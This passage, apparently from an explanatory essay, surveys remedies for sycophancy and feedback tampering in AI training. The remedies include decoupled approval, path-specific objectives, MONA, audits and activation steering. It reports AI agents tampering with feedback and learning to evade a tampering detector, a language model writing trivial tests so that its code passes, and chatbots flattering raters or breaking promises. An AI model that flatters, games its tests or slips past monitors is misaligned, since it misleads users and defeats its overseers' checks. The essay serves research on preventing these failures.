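A penalty corrects the reward after raters have biased it, but developers could instead try to collect less biased ratings. Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why a rater might prefer an answer that agrees with a false belief. The rater may find the answer kinder to the user, or may share the belief and think the answer is right. If the second reason matters, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, because that person holds the belief. They therefore conjecture that having different people write the prompts and rate the answers would produce less sycophantic models.

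Suppose 20 percent of people hold some misconception. They choose the answer that agrees with it 90 percent of the time, and everyone else chooses that answer 30 percent of the time. If users with the misconception rate the replies to their own questions, the agreeing answer wins 90 percent of comparisons. If the company gives the same replies to randomly chosen raters, the agreeing answer wins only 42 percent, so the reward favours correcting the misconception.

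No one has tested the conjecture. A fair test would have the people who wrote the prompts and other people rate the same answers, then compare the ratings and the models trained on them. Even if the conjecture is right, separating raters from prompt writers would do little about misconceptions that most raters share, or about raters who choose the kinder answer on the user's behalf. It would also rule out the thumbs-up and heart reactions that companies can collect cheaply from users, which contain information about what users wanted that a stranger would have to guess.

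Raters who lack skill or information need help more than they need replacing. Two proposed forms of help are debate and amplification. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person decides between them. In amplification, the person uses copies of the model as assistants while judging its work. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) mentions both as ways to get better approval from people but tests neither.

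Earlier evidence is mixed on whether such help would work. Corrections did much better with Claude 2's reward model when they included explanations, and this result supports giving raters the reasons against an answer as well as the answer. However, Wen and colleagues' evaluators became less accurate as the model's arguments improved. An opposing argument might have exposed the mistakes, but an assistant that argues persuasively for the wrong side could make raters even less accurate. If raters notice errors as poorly as Hackenburg and colleagues' participants did, giving them two long arguments may only increase the number of errors they miss.

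Better arguments also can't help when a rater already knows the truth and still enjoys flattery. Developers then have to decide that the reward should not follow the rater's preference, and use a penalty or written guidelines to depart from it.

### Keeping the model's influence out of its reward

Remedies for a corrupted feedback channel keep the rater's standards but change which feedback the model learns from, so that the model no longer gains reward by influencing a rater.

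Uesato and colleagues propose decoupled approval, in which the policy independently picks two actions in each situation. It carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. Only that rating trains the policy. If the action carried out distorts the supervisor's judgment, the distortion affects the rating of an unrelated query.

Suppose a chatbot can give a plain reply, which deserves a rating of 1, or a gushing one, which deserves 0. The gushing reply also puts the user in such a good mood that they add 5 to whatever they rate next. Under ordinary training, the user rates the reply they were just sent, so the plain reply earns 1 and the gushing reply earns 5. If the chatbot instead sends one reply and asks the user to rate another, choosing the type of each independently and with equal probability, the bonus adds an average of 2.5 to both types. The plain reply then averages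 3.5 and the gushing reply 2.5, which restores the plain reply's one-point advantage.

The proof relies on this cancellation. Uesato and colleagues assume that

observed approval = true approval of the query + c

where c depends on the situation that the agent's action has produced but not on the query. Because the agent chooses the action and the query independently, c doesn't change the average direction of training. They also assume that the supervisor gives accurate approval and can foresee an action's long-term consequences.

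They tested the method in REALab, the simulated world where agents can distort their feedback by moving blocks. The next table shows results for the task with apples and a locked door.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards, with no way to distort them | 6% | 14.8 |

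Most of the improvement came before decoupling, because agents that learned from approval of their immediate action had no incentive to seek out the blocks. Decoupling removed most of the remaining tampering. However, the approval came from a network trained on the true rewards, so these agents had a far better supervisor than any human rater.

Decoupled approval is poorly suited to conversation. Uesato and colleagues point out that the proof fails for "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the ratings of queries about the same action. Persuasion often has this effect, since a chatbot that convinces a user of a false claim will improve that user's ratings of any answer that repeats it. A more basic difficulty is that a rater has to read an answer to judge it, and by then the answer may have flattered or misled them, whereas a supervisor can judge a robot's proposed action before the robot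 performs it. Decoupled approval could therefore help with moods and habits that carry over from earlier messages, but it gives little protection against the influence of the answer under review.

Everitt and colleagues' remedy needs no separate query. The agent learns how its behaviour affects the feedback it receives. It then predicts what the reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, safe policy, and judges its actual behaviour by that reward function. In the grid world with rocks and diamonds, the safe policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The user would then have corrected the settings, so the agent collects diamonds whatever the current settings are.

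For a chatbot, the safe policy might be to answer plainly and without praise. The rater in the earlier example approves of 80 percent of correct answers and 40 percent of incorrect ones, but these figures rise to 95 and 90 percent after a period of flattery. A model trained on the flattered ratings gains only 5 percentage points of approval by correcting an incorrect answer. A model trained on the ratings this person would have given without the flattery gains 40 points, and it gains nothing from the flattery. A company might approximate those ratings by asking people who have used only a plain chatbot to rate the new model's answers, though a single answer could still mislead them.

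Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent has no reason to influence its reward function except to learn more about what that function would have been under the safe policy. Even that incentive could cause trouble, since the agent might interrogate its user to find out. The agent must also be able to predict that function, which requires people to respond to the safe policy and the real one in stable ways that it can learn. The proof assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This is reasonable for software but false of a person, whose standards affect which questions they ask and what they do with the answers.

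The remedy can also discard good changes in how people rate. If a chatbot teaches a programmer to recognise insecure code, the programmer will start to rate it lower. Under the safe policy they would never have learned this, so an agent that follows the counterfactual ratings may ignore the improvement.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise both of these methods and drop the assumption that a person's standards have no direct effect on the world. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A person's political beliefs are an example. Their method scores an action as if the delicate part had developed in the way it would have under some default action, while everything else responds to what the agent really did:

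score of action a = reward if the agent does a, with the delicate part as it would be under the default

In one illustration, an agent's goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts, and a person is blocking the short path. The short path earns 10 points, and the long path earns 1 because the ice cream melts on the way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. The path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. Although it has no incentive to move the person, it still adapts to changes in the person's position, so it takes the short path if the person falls in by accident.

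The researchers also simulated a system that recommends articles and earns a point for each click. Ordinary training gradually gave users narrower and more predictable tastes. Path-specific training slowed this drift without meaningfully reducing the accuracy of the recommendations, and added less than 15 percent to training time. But it did not stop the drift, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes somewhat.

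A chatbot could meet the method's mathematical condition perfectly and still make its users more opinionated as a side effect of giving them answers they already like. The method therefore needs an assumption the paper calls stability, which is that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. It also needs an estimate of how people would have developed under the default. Experiments alone cannot supply this estimate for effects over more than one step, so developers would need a good simulation of their users or further assumptions about them.

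*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, trains an agent using only the reward for its current step. To keep the agent from becoming short-sighted, an overseer adds approval for actions that seem likely to be useful later. The overseer has to judge each action in advance, since approval that depends on results can bring the original problem back.

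In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write valid but trivial tests that were easy to pass. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned a lower measured reward but wrote much better programs.

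A chatbot could similarly flatter someone early in a conversation to get generous ratings later. If the flattery loses 1 point now and earns 3 later, ordinary training rewards the net gain of 2, while MONA counts only the loss. But if the flattery earns a point immediately, MONA rewards it too. According to the paper, MONA cannot fix sycophancy within a single response, and the agent still has an incentive to manipulate whoever gives the approval. These limits apply to some of the most relevant evidence, since the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments needed only one or two turns.

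MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise as good in advance. Its developers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because the harm those systems could do was limited. They intended it for systems whose plans people could no longer follow.

### Treating a learned goal

If the model has learned to pursue approval, the first task is to detect that goal. Marks and colleagues tested whether auditors could do this with the model they had trained to please reward models. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three discovered it. The fourth could question the model but could not inspect its internal workings or training data.

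That result is encouraging for companies that audit their own models, but less so for outsiders. However, this planted goal had left documents in the training data, and a goal that emerged from ordinary ratings would leave none. Even if an audit found such a goal, the developers would still need a way to correct it.

One option is to change the model's activations while it runs. Papadatos and Freedman describe earlier experiments in which researchers calculated a direction for sycophancy in two Llama 2 models. Subtracting the direction reduced sycophancy as expected, but so did adding it, and the method worked poorly on open-ended questions. Vennemeyer and colleagues later achieved more selective steering, which is useful to a developer who knows which behaviour to suppress. But if a model pursues approval by several methods, suppressing one leaves the others available.

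Internal monitoring has similar limits. Developers can use a probe that recognises agreement to detect when a model endorses a claim it represents as false, but not to determine whether it does so to win approval or out of habit. The detector that Wen and colleagues tried on misleading programs did little better than guessing.

Developers can also change what a model believes about its training. In Højmark and colleagues' tests, documents claiming that the grader rewarded honesty made the late version of o3 break far fewer promises. But the model might stop behaving honestly once it learned that the claim was false, and further training could teach it this if the real reward favours flattery.

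It would be safer to make the documents true by rewarding honesty when it conflicts with approval. Moving the coin in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agents in the same way. The equivalent for a chatbot would be a training case in which the user is plainly wrong, wants to hear that they are right and cannot check the answer, and the score comes from an answer key.

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, raters missed the user's mistake in 100 cases, and a model that sought their approval did better than an accurate one. If the developers score those 100 answers against a key, the accurate model earns 1,000 points and a model that tells its users what they want to hear earns 900. This separates honesty from pleasing the user but not from pursuing a high score, because a reward seeker that guessed how the scoring worked would also give the accurate answer. Detecting that goal requires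 situations where the model believes the scoring is wrong, such as those Højmark and colleagues created.

### When the remedy does not match the fault

Protecting raters from influence leaves any bias they already had in place. Suppose a company removes all of the model's influence on its raters, and 60 percent of them still prefer the agreeing answer. The reward gap remains 0.405, and training increases agreement as much as it would have without the protection.

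The papers on these methods acknowledge this limitation. Uesato and colleagues assume accurate approval, and Everitt and colleagues say that preventing tampering does not solve the problem of specifying a good reward. But a developer who measured only tampering could easily miss it, since the measurements would show complete success. The counterfactual method could even entrench the bias. If a model's honest answers gradually taught raters to value correction, their new ratings would favour honesty, but the method would set them aside and use the old ones.

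The reverse mistake is to penalise a particular behaviour when the model can get approval in other ways. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering in REALab and penalised the agent whenever the network detected it. The detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had never trained against it. The researchers then trained a new agent with the penalty, and it learned to move the blocks a little at a time. It tampered without setting off the detector in 46 percent of episodes. Its overall rate of tampering was 84 percent, no better than that of an agent trained without the penalty.

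A chatbot's options are at least as varied. One that loses reward for endorsing false beliefs could praise the user's reasoning, leave out inconvenient facts or change the subject. In one small example, the booking chatbot learned to discourage trips after filters had removed its false confirmations. A penalty works best when the bias is specific and the detector covers nearly all of it. It works poorly against a general incentive to look good, because the incentive remains after the penalty blocks one way of satisfying it.

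The timing of the correction also matters. If the developers correct the 100 bad ratings only after the model has learned to seek approval, nothing in the corrected reward favours replacing that goal with honesty. The model would stop flattering raters on questions like those in training, but could start again wherever raters were easier to please. This may be why some reward tampering survived in Anthropic's experiment after retraining against sycophancy, though it could also have survived because the model learned tampering and sycophancy as separate habits.

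Changing the model's goal while leaving a faulty reward in place is no better. Steering the model's activations or rewriting its instructions, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, may suppress flattery for a while, but the next round of training on the same reward would push the model back towards agreement.

### Combining remedies under uncertainty

Each remedy leaves a different gap, so a developer who is unsure of the diagnosis has good reason to use more than one. The researchers who proposed these remedies mostly agree. The MONA paper recommends pairing its method with better oversight of single answers. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a tampering detector with training that gives the agent no incentive to tamper. Otherwise, the incentive could push the agent towards tampering that the detector misses.

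Combining every preventive measure would be wasteful because not every system is exposed to every fault. If paid annotators rate a set of answers once and never use the trained model, the model can't influence their later ratings, so elaborate protection for the feedback channel would achieve very little. That protection is much more useful for a companion chatbot that learns from the reactions of people who talk to it every day. A developer can find out which case is closer with fairly little effort, by asking users to rate a fixed set of answers when they join and again some months later. This would show whether their standards were changing, especially if the developer compared them with a similar group that used a plainer model.

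Developers should usually repair the objective first. These repairs have the most direct evidence behind them, and the other remedies depend on them, since neither decoupled approval nor MONA can correct bad judgments. Questions with known answers are particularly valuable because developers can use them to detect a biased reward, correct it and distinguish honesty from pleasing the user. Developers should keep some of these questions out of training, because once a model has trained against a test, a good score no longer shows whether it has become honest or has only learned the test. Probes likewise lose much of their value as monitors if training also uses them as a penalty.

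Skilled raters take longer and charge more, and approval given in advance requires people who can predict consequences. The agents that learned from decoupled approval needed roughly 100 million steps in a simulated world, where a network could supply the approval. No company could buy that many judgments from people. A reward model could supply most of them instead, but it might introduce errors of its own.

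Remedies can also interfere with each other. Suppose that separate raters remove all the bias in the 30 percent example, but the developers forget to remove the penalty of 0.405. At β = 5, the model's agreement with false beliefs falls from 30 percent to about 5 percent. But if the detector sometimes mistakes true beliefs for false ones, the penalty also trains the model to contradict people who are right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that agreement is often the correct response, so a test that counts only undue agreement would miss this damage.

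For that reason, it is better to introduce the remedies one at a time where the risk allows, and to measure both kinds of error after each change. This is slower, and a company that has already released a harmful model may have to withdraw it before investigating. But if a developer applies five remedies at once and the model improves, the improvement will be as hard to explain as the failure of the GPT-4o update was for OpenAI.
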